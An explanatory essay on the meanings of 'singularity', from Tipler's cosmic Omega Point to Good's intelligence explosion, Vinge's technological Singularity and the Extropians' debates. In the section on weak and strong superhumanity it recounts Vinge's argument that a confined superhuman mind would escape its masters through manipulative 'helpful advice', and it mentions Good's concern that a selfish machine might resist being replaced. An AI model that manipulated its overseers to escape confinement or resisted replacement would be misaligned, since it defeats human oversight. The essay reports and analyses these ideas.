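# The Singularity as a final state of the universe, and how it differs from an intelligence explosion

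## What does "singularity" mean, and what is being claimed about the universe?

The Singularity is a possible future event, the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that our models of the future will fail once such minds exist. Many people also use the word for an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's 1960s term for a self-accelerating series in which machines design better machines. Both ideas concern what may happen on Earth fairly soon.

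Some writers also use "singularity" for the far larger idea that the universe, or perhaps universes in general, tends towards a final state in which organisation and information processing are as great as they can be, called here the "cosmic endpoint". Its best-known version is the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point, a final state of a collapsing universe in which an infinite amount of information is stored and processed. Because the cosmic endpoint and the intelligence explosion share a name, readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

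### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or otherwise stops having a definite value. The cosmology blog telescoper (2022) gives the example of Newton's formula for the gravitational pull between two bodies, which contains 1/r², where r is the distance between them. Setting r to zero gives an infinite force. That result need not correspond to anything in nature, because the formula treats the bodies as points and real bodies have a size.

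For history, the interesting singularities are those that occur in time. Suppose a quantity grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date, say year 100. Starting from year 0, the quantity takes 50 years to double, then 25 years to double again, then 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to exactly 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100, when the formula divides by zero. An exponential, by contrast, has a constant doubling time. If it doubles every 50 years, it will be about a million times its original size after a thousand years, and it will keep growing, but it will never become infinite.

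Exponential growth and growth toward a singularity differ in how the growth rate behaves. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) works through both cases for a population N. If N grows by a constant percentage each year, then dN/dt = rN, and the solution is an exponential. If the percentage itself rises in proportion to N, then dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant, and the solution is N = C/(tₛ − t), with the singularity at the date tₛ. In this second case, the inverse, 1/N, falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at tₛ, where N becomes infinite.

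World population did follow such a curve for about three centuries. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one in 1960 and, partly as a joke, had it reach infinity on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. With newer data, Yakovenko found a good fit from 1700 to 2000 and a singularity in 2030. But growth slowed and began to fall behind von Foerster's curve around 1993, partly because birth rates were declining, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). His date has now passed with about eight billion people alive. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, and took it as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, not a literal infinity. It seems right to read any singularity from a fitted curve this way, as a reason to think that the equation will stop holding before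 the date arrives. The curve can't be used to predict what will happen instead.

### Singularities in general relativity

Physicists use the word in a related sense. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves spacetime, and in some solutions of the equations spacetime has an edge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion for a singularity is a path on which a particle or an observer would "run out of world" after a finite time. Paths that fall into a standard black hole end this way, and so does every path in our universe when traced back towards the Big Bang. A universe that stopped expanding and collapsed would have a final singularity, in which all paths into the future end and density becomes infinite.

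It is a separate question whether any of this infinity is real. In *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, Romero (2026) revisits the theorem that Roger Penrose proved in 1965. Penrose assumed a closed surface from which even outgoing light converges, along with conditions on energy and causality, and deduced that at least one path of light must end. He did not deduce that curvature becomes infinite there. Romero concludes that a singularity is a sign that a model is incomplete, not an object. Some philosophers and physicists accept singularities as features of the world, but according to *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025), the dominant attitude is to treat them as a reason to look for a deeper theory that joins gravity with quantum mechanics. The claim that a final singularity could supply infinite resources for thought therefore relies on general relativity where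 most physicists trust it least.

### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The word "singularity" came to be applied to human history through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing and game theory. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Ulam wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

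People have since relied heavily on this one sentence. In it, Ulam summarizes a conversation without giving its date or making clear which of the two men chose the word. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include the first draft, which Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 with an apology for its haste, and the sentence has the same wording there. It describes an acceleration and a limit to what can continue. It gives no date for the limit and no cause other than the acceleration, and it doesn't mention superhuman machines. In the published text, it follows von Neumann's worry that humanity may lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, so his subject may well have been culture as much as engineering.

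"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, which both men knew. The function 1/(T − t) has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, where its value goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity, a function has no limit, not even an infinite one, and it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any distance of the point, however small. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, his image was one of unpredictability more than runaway growth, but Ulam doesn't indicate whether he did. A page later, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting to "analytic continuation", the extension of a function beyond the region where it is first known, which singularities can block. Ulam adds that von Neumann's forecasts before and during the Second World War were mostly right, but that the calamity he expected soon after it never came.

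Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993 and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. In a 2001 interview, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing" as his own, because his own depends on the creation of something smarter than people. Vinge also didn't need the mathematics of infinite growth. He took his image from the centre of a black hole in a 1983 magazine piece, and the growth he described in the 1993 essay was an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has no singularity.

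### Bits, computation, entropy and complexity

The idea of a cosmic Singularity relies on several more terms. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million. A computation is a physical process that changes bits according to a rule, whether the bits are in a chip, on an abacus or in nerve cells. Information processing here includes both storing and changing bits. Storage can happen without computation, as in a library.

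Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system match what we can observe from outside. In a tray of a hundred coins, only one arrangement fits the description "all heads", while about 10²⁹ fit "fifty heads and fifty tails". If you start with all heads and keep shaking the tray, you will end up near an even mix and almost certainly never return to all heads, although no physical law prevents it. The same reasoning applies to the molecules in a closed system, but the numbers are vastly larger, so the system's entropy tends to rise.

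Complexity is the amount of structure in a system. A salt crystal has little because one small pattern repeats throughout, and a gas in equilibrium has little because it has almost no pattern. A living cell has a lot because it has many different parts in particular relations to one another. No single formula for complexity is generally accepted, and rival measures can rank the same things in a different order. One common measure of information is the length of the shortest complete description of an object. By that measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of a novel, though it is not better organised. So the state with the most information need not be the most organised, and a claim that the universe is heading for both at once is two separate claims.

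### Three fates for a universe

What a universe can compute depends on how long it lasts and on what happens to its matter and energy. In the simplest models, which contain only matter, gravity slows the expansion of the universe as it slows a stone thrown upwards. If there is enough matter, the expansion stops and reverses, and the universe ends in a Big Crunch, a final singularity. Otherwise the expansion continues for ever but keeps slowing down.

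According to STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe*, researchers assumed that gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe until observations of exploding stars in 1998 showed it was speeding up. They named the unknown cause dark energy and now estimate that it makes up about 70% of the content of the universe. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, an energy of space itself whose density stays constant as space expands. Under a cosmological constant, the distances between remote galaxies eventually grow exponentially, so they never become infinite. A stronger kind of dark energy could make those distances infinite at a definite date, which cosmologists call a Big Rip. This would be a finite-time singularity of the same kind that von Foerster fitted to population.

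Current evidence favours accelerating expansion but does not settle whether the acceleration will last. STFC reports that the headline results of the Dark Energy Survey, which studied hundreds of millions of galaxies, support a constant dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) notes that the survey's final results do not quite fit the leading theory. A November 2025 claim that the expansion is already slowing seems to have been mistaken. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) describes a reanalysis by Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues, who find that the expansion is still speeding up. Dark energy could nevertheless be weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes endless expansion as the conventional view and a Big Crunch as a remote possibility raised by some new data. A physicist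 writing in National Geographic urges caution about inferring a collapse from weakening dark energy, because it would still push the universe apart, and a collapse would require it to pull instead.

### The cosmic claim in three parts

People who say that the universe is heading for a cosmic endpoint are usually asserting several things together. Three of them need separate tests:

1. A state of maximal information processing is physically possible.
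2. Our universe tends towards such a state.
3. Universes in general tend towards such a state.

The claim of possibility depends largely on what "maximal" means. If it means only a peak, the claim is trivial, because any universe in which information processing rises for a while and then dies away has one. The claim becomes interesting if "maximal" means as much processing as the laws of physics could ever permit, or an infinite amount. We can then use physics to assess it directly, by considering the time, energy and temperatures that each of the three fates would leave available.

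Saying that something tends to happen is a stronger claim than saying that it is possible. Sandcastles are physically possible on any sandy beach, for example, but they don't appear unless someone builds them. A defender of the second thesis therefore needs either a law that drives matter towards greater organisation or a reason to think that living things will survive, spread and choose to organise it. The rise of entropy does not appear to be such a law. Whether it leaves room for one is an open question, and answering it requires a specific measure of complexity.

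The thesis about universes in general is that they converge, meaning that many different starting conditions lead to the same end state. Such an end state is called an attractor. The bottom of a bowl, for example, is an attractor for a marble released anywhere on the bowl's side. Proving that our own universe is heading toward a cosmic endpoint would not prove convergence, because our universe might have started in an unusual condition or have unusual laws. Defenders of the thesis have to specify which universes they mean and how much those universes may differ. Astronomers can observe only our universe, and they cannot observe its end.

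## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and began publishing science fiction in 1965, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. For about thirty years he used the word "Singularity" in novels, essays and talks, always to mean an event in human history. The argument behind it came earlier, from I. J. Good.

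### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, needed only a few sentences for the argument. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
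3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, in a series that leaves human intelligence far behind.

This series is the intelligence explosion. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

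The fourth step does not follow directly from the third, because a machine could be a better designer than people and still be unable to design something better than itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes this gap. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. The first machine can improve on the best human designs, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

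But a series that always rises need not rise far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Intelligence then keeps rising forever but never gets more than about 21% above the first machine's. So Good's conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly, and the four steps don't support that assumption. The conclusion also requires that we can compare intelligence between very different systems, which Chalmers grants only as a simplification.

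The argument also assumes that someone builds the first machine. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a reason to expect this. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them were in human form, so he thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and the baby Newton's only a little more again. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The time evolution took is at best a rough guide to what engineers will find difficult, and Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself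 instead.

In the 1962 paper he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he thought it was more likely than not to happen before the end of the twentieth century. Both predictions were wrong, but that counts against his timing more than his argument, because none of the argument's steps includes a date.

People often confuse Good's argument with another one about speed. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years, as population does in von Foerster's curve. Chalmers credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and points out that it is independent of Good's, because a mind can become faster without becoming cleverer, and vice versa. He expects the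 laws of physics to stop either process short of infinity, though perhaps far beyond human ability.

Good also anticipated some of what readers now associate with Vinge. In 1965 he expected the intelligence explosion to transform society in an "unimaginable way", and he declined to guess the principles on which later machines would work. Vinge made this unimaginable change central to his idea. He also extended the argument to minds that are not machines, and he rejected the hope that people would stay in charge. In 1962 Good had wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations. Vinge replied in 1993 that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

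### The black hole and the writers' wall

Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that this transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

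Vinge compared the Singularity to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, rather than to the event horizon, the boundary from which no light returns. At the centre, in Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge's comparison is therefore about rules that stop working as well as an inability to see ahead. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) added that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

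The comparison with a black hole is inexact. General relativity breaks down at the centre of a black hole whoever is using it, but Vinge's Singularity prevents prediction by people, because they would have to anticipate minds better than their own. The new minds might understand their world perfectly well. Unpredictability in Vinge's sense therefore depends on who is predicting, and it is also a matter of degree. Someone who plays chess against a far stronger opponent can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. When Vinge told the journalist Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, he claimed more than his argument supports. In a 1998 debate, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated unpredictability as a separate claim that could fail even if superintelligence arrived.

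Vinge had run into the problem as a writer. In his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", he had raised a chimpanzee to human intelligence. In a passage that *True Names...And Other Dangers* (Leggiere, 1998) reproduces, he looked back on such stories and said that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss". In the *Omni* column he complained that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. By 1993 he was writing that more and more writers of technically careful science fiction could feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, he wrote, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to whatever came after humanity.

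In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters travel into the future inside "bobbles", sealed regions in which no time passes, and emerge to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared. According to SF Encyclopedia, the novel implies that the Singularity took place during the time they skipped. Vinge never shows it. His characters see only the world before and after, as human characters must if the event is beyond human understanding. Afterward, the Earth is still there, almost empty, and the universe has not reached a final state.

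### Four routes to a greater mind

Vinge gave his fullest statement at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater than human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
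- Connections between computers and their users might become so close that the users would themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Good's argument directly covers only the first of these. Vinge called those that built on people "intelligence amplification", and he thought this was very likely easier than artificial intelligence because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested some modest projects, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but one of his reviewers pointed out that it could create a sinister elite. Vinge conceded that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

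Vinge used the number of routes to the Singularity as part of his case that it would occur. Vinge (2010) called the breadth of relevant research one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity, since hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on it, many without knowing it. This is a fair point because a single failure would not block every route, but the routes are not fully independent. Three of the four depend heavily on better computer hardware, and he later added that the fourth, the biological route, depends on it indirectly.

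Vinge explained why progress would speed up by comparing three ways of solving problems. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals. Vinge considered the rise of humankind the best analogy for the Singularity.

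Without superhuman minds, he expected rapid progress to bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished between two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep one locked up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using their results safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house and having only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape.

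Vinge called a mind that is like a human mind but faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind differs from a human mind in quality. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog thoughts unless someone also rewired it. He said that most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity.

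Vinge thought it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. A self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He argued that our ideas of good and evil might not carry over, because they presuppose separate, fairly stable minds with limited communication between them. This is a more specific reason than speed alone for prediction to fail. If Vinge is right, we would not know how many persons there were in such a world or what they wanted.

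The distinction also matters for the argument about escape. Even a weakly superhuman prisoner has an advantage only if its masters let enough information in and out, and Vinge didn't show that every useful form of confinement would allow that. He relied instead on competition, since stricter rules would make a machine less capable and rivals would prefer one without them.

### The date

Vinge predicted in the abstract of his 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he endorsed the same dates in 2003 and 2010.

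As of December 2026, almost twenty-two years of the window have passed and four remain. Machines outdo people at a growing range of intellectual work, but they don't yet meet the definition in his later talks, which requires creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". His prediction has therefore been neither fulfilled nor refuted.

He based the window mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Chalmers objected in 2010 that software was the bigger bottleneck. Vinge's dates are also only for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, not for how long the transition takes. It might be over in a few hundred hours in a "hard takeoff". In comments from 2003, which he published with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he wrote that a "soft takeoff" might last for decades, or even more than a century. He much preferred the soft version,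 which would leave time to plan, but people might then never agree on when the Singularity began or ended.

### What if it never comes?

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In 1993 he mentioned the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds, but he gave more space to hardware. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could put the gap at a factor of ten billion. In that case, he said, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever wake up. By 2010 he judged that hardware was still on track, so this warning sign had not appeared.

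In the 2003 comments, Vinge said he had missed the strongest objection, which is that we might have enough computing power and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He offered a half-serious law for such a world, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software, with no runaway.

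Vinge did not think that people could choose to prevent the Singularity. He wrote in 1993 that if it can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others, and he lists disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention among the things that might. Vinge's stronger claim assumes that no group of governments could ever enforce a ban on all their rivals, and he asserted this without much argument.

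Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, worked out the alternative in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes thinking over thousands of years. He still considered the Singularity the likeliest outcome short of catastrophe. But he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects collapse, demand for better hardware dries up, and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts wander around their care homes asking where the Singularity is. He then sketched three longer futures:

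- In "A Return to MADness", nuclear powers go back to threatening each other with mutual assured destruction, and the threat may be carried out in a single bad afternoon.
- In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and civilisation lasts for tens of thousands of years.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters knock civilisation down again and again, and it recovers each time unless one of them kills everyone.

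Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. His main remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that humanity's survival would not depend on one planet. He also recommended research into extending human life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years would plan that far ahead.

### An event in human history

The 2007 talk is good evidence that Vinge's idea depends little on a direction in nature. If he had believed that history or the universe was bound to become more organised, he would have seen a failure of software as only a delay. He thought that our species might become something greater within 20,000 or 50,000 years even without a Singularity, but also that it might go through repeated cycles or die out.

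Vinge's Singularity begins when intelligence exceeds the human level, and he set no upper level at which it would be complete. He argued in 1993 that a mind that lived forever at the same capacity would eventually resemble a repeating tape loop, so an immortal mind would have to keep growing. He was describing what would make an endless life worth living, which doesn't imply that the growth would converge on anything. By 2010 he thought that the Cambrian Explosion, the appearance of many complex new forms of life about half a billion years ago, might be a better analogy than the rise of humankind. If so, we should expect a variety of minds. He suggested that these minds, still vulnerable to disasters, would want to keep ordinary humans around as a backup.

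Vinge's 1993 essay mentions the fate of the universe only once, in a parenthesis. He wrote that immortality would be achievable, or at least a lifetime "as long as we can make the universe survive". He cited the physicist Freeman Dyson on life in an ever-expanding universe, and a book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, but he did not discuss their physics, and the rest of the essay does not depend on it.

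Vinge sometimes used grander language. He told Kelly that technology is continuous with the rise of multicellular life and "headed someplace", though he added "probably". He ended the essay with Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension. Vinge was sympathetic to larger visions, but he didn't offer a theory of where the universe is going in these lines, and he called his own vision "very narrow" in the Kelly interview.

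Vinge came closest to a claim about the wider universe when he suggested that Singularities might explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps those civilisations have become too strange for us to interact with. If so, Singularities have happened many times, yet the sky still looks to us as if no intelligence had shaped it. That would, if anything, weaken the argument that a Singularity visibly reorganises the cosmos.

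### Powers and the Transcend

The idea of the Singularity as a final state of the universe owes something to Vinge's novels. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a mind or machine's location in the galaxy limits how well it can work. Near the centre, thought fails. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where superhuman machines and faster-than-light travel are impossible. The Beyond lies farther out and has starships and trading civilisations. The Transcend, at the outer edge, is home to godlike intelligences called Powers. Characters who study the Powers call their subject "applied theology".

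The Transcend is a region of space that exists at the same time as all the others, and the many Powers have different aims and can kill one another. None of this resembles a final state, though readers could easily take it for a prediction of how minds will develop. The zones also solve the writer's problem from 1983, because they let characters of roughly human intelligence have adventures in space while the superhuman minds stay mostly offstage. Vinge admitted in 2003 that science-fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for this purpose.

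He used the same imagined galaxy for the opposite case in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), set about 30,000 years earlier. Salon (1999) warned his fans that the novel contained no artificial superbeing. The review *A Finite Future* (2011) explains that Vinge had to leave out artificial intelligence because he believed it would lead to a Singularity. The novel's programmers are archaeologists who dig through thousands of years of old code. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) used the novel to illustrate a future in which hardware stops improving. In the same talk, he compared himself speculating about software after the Singularity to a tadpole speculating about the management of wetlands, and said that such speculation "goes beyond futurology into fantasy".

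## What did the Extropians mean by the Singularity?

In the 1990s, the people who argued most about Vinge's idea were the Extropians, a loose group of writers, programmers and scientists who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the desire for new capacities is as old as our species, but the Extropians developed a vocabulary for this desire and started a magazine, *Extropy*. Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue in 1988. Members argued about the Singularity for years on an email list that started in 1991.

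### Extropy and perpetual progress

Bell coined the word "extropy" as an opposite to entropy, and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Unlike entropy, it is not a physical quantity. Physicists can calculate the entropy of a tray of coins by counting arrangements, but they have no formula for combining a system's order with its vitality, and one can rise while the other falls. They therefore couldn't test a claim that the extropy of the universe is rising. The Extropians mostly used the word for the things they valued.

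More turned those values into the Extropian Principles, which he revised several times. The 1998 version begins with "Perpetual Progress", the ideal of overcoming one limit after another and expanding into the universe without end. This seems to rule out a cosmic endpoint, because progress would have to stop once the universe was as organised as it could be. The definition of extropy creates the same difficulty, because one of its five ingredients is capacity for improvement, which a perfect state would lack.

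Yet progress can go on forever and still have a limit. If you walk half the remaining distance to a wall each day, you get closer every day but never arrive. Tipler's Omega Point is similar in that the beings in his collapsing universe would always have more thinking ahead of them and would never live in the final state. Anders Sandberg was a Swedish student who ran a large website on transhumanism, the wider movement to which the Extropians belonged. He went further in criticizing Tipler, pointing out that beings with infinite subjective time might never settle into any one state.

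An Extropian could therefore accept Tipler's scenario without giving up perpetual progress, but would have to treat the Omega Point as something that life approaches but never reaches. The Principles are advice for people and give no reason to think that the universe will develop in the same direction.

### One word, several definitions

Sandberg also kept the movement's lexicon and credited many of its coinages to a person and a year. The D entries in the Transhuman Page's *Word Page* include "deathism", the glorification or acceptance of death, and "disasterbation", David Krieger's 1993 word for idly fantasising about catastrophes without asking how likely they are. When a list member researching a story asked for a glossary of the Singularity, Sandberg (1997) sent him to this collection in *Re: REQUEST: Singularity Glossary* and named AI, nanotechnology and posthumans among the related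 terms.

In a definition that Nanotechnology Now reprints, Sandberg describes the Singularity as a point or short period in our future when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", and after which nobody can reliably conceive of anything. He expected nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer, to drive the acceleration. Vinge starts his definition with the creation of a greater intelligence, whereas Sandberg starts with the acceleration and treats AI as one of several causes. By Sandberg's definition, a Singularity could in principle happen without any superhuman mind, if technology changed fast enough.

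On his page about the Singularity, Sandberg admitted that the word had no clear definition. He gave its usual meaning as a time when society, science and the economy change too fast for us to imagine the result, and humanity becomes posthumanity. But he noted that the Extropians' own FAQ used the word for the time when technological development will be at its fastest. He also quoted a joke from a *Godling's Glossary*, which defines the Singularity as a black hole in the Extropian worldview, so that no light can be shed on what lies beyond it.

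Of these definitions, only the one in the frequently asked questions mentions a maximum, and that maximum is in the speed of change rather than the level of technology. Suppose that the level of technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then levelling off at 100. In the simplest such curve, the logistic, growth is proportional to the level already reached multiplied by the room still left. When the level is 10, that product is 10 × 90, or 900. At 50 it is 50 × 50, or 2,500, its highest value, and by 90 it is back to 900. A Singularity in this sense would therefore happen when technology was only halfway to its highest level, and long before it got there.

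Sandberg later tried to separate the meanings. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who preferred to call the Singularity "the Spike", summarised the result in 1998:

- In the Transcension, we become something more than human, through augmentation or uploading, and what we become is unknowable.
- At the Inflexion Point, progress that has been getting steeper begins to slow down.
- At the Prediction Horizon, or Wall, the world becomes too strange for us to predict or understand.

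The Inflexion Point is the midpoint of the S-shaped curve, where the runaway ends, so it is almost the opposite of a runaway. The Prediction Horizon is a limit on how far ahead people can predict, and they could reach it even if no one transcended.

Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it was the most overwhelming. He complained that people tended to end discussions by declaring that nothing could be predicted after it, much as believers end them by invoking the will of God. He also worried that people could too easily see the Transcension as destiny and feel helpless.

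Bostrom instead distinguished between verticality (extremely fast technological development), superintelligence, and unpredictability. Vinge appeared to believe in all three, but Bostrom asked what we should say if the first two came true and the third did not. We could say that there was no Singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but one that people had to settle to avoid misunderstanding one another.

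Bostrom wanted to drop unpredictability from the definition, because if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody could have a reason to act now to make it go well. He thought we could predict some things, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected the colonised region to settle into one of several end states, depending on whose values prevailed. He called this the track hypothesis.

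### Hanson's symposium

Broderick and Bostrom were both writing for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a symposium that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. People had been discussing the Singularity for years, but so broadly that hardly anyone examined a single claim for long, so Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians' list.

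The symposium's invitees included I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, the two physicists best known for writing about life in the far future of the universe. None of the three was among the thirteen people who commented, and the discussion was almost entirely about the coming century.

Hanson's own comment attacked the claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster. Suppose an engineer needs a year to make itself 1% smarter, and each further 1% takes the same amount of work. The engineer works about 1% faster after every step, so the steps get shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into 101 years. Hanson objected that later improvements would take more work, because engineers make the easy ones first. If each step took 2% more work than the one before, every step would take longer than the last, and there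 would be no explosion.

He offered some evidence that difficulty does rise in this way. Average IQ scores had climbed steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much more capable, yet chip performance was not doubling any faster, because chips had also become harder to design. These examples show that feedback between intelligence and technology can be mild when people can improve their tools and schooling but can't redesign their brains. The feedback might not stay mild once a designer can rebuild itself.

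Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He argued that a goldfish can't understand us because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and a developed science of minds. He expected us to understand the general nature of minds far more capable than our own. He thought our view of the future fades gradually into a fog of possibilities rather than ending at an opaque wall. He asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable", which had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain date.

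More, the co-founder of the movement, did not expect a Singularity either, and predicted a "Surge" instead. He had no doubt that someone would eventually build an AI with human abilities, but he saw no reason why it should quickly produce something much better. The world already had many humans, and they had not yet raised their own intelligence to a higher level. Speeding up human-level minds would help only so much, because they would still have to wait for experimental results and for slower people to cooperate. He also thought that even a true superintelligence would need money and partners, and would have to work largely at the pace of the companies around it.

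It can be misleading to call the Singularity an Extropian doctrine, since an Extropian could believe in perpetual progress and expect it to be continuous. More's argument assumes that superintelligences would be few or would be slow to act in the physical world, and he conceded that robots and mature nanotechnology could change that. But More had written the Extropian Principles, and nobody appears to have thought his argument contradicted them.

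Other symposium members objected mainly to the mathematical term "singularity". Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, remarked that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that real processes meet resistance, as a falling stone meets air, and that an equation that includes this resistance no longer goes to infinity. Peter McCluskey feared that the term's mathematical connotations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine an abrupt jump where they should expect an S-shaped curve. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead.

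### What Vinge would defend

Vinge conceded to McCluskey that the name's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion of infinity, which he had never intended. He liked McCluskey's term "transcendence", apart from its religious overtones. He now claimed only that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

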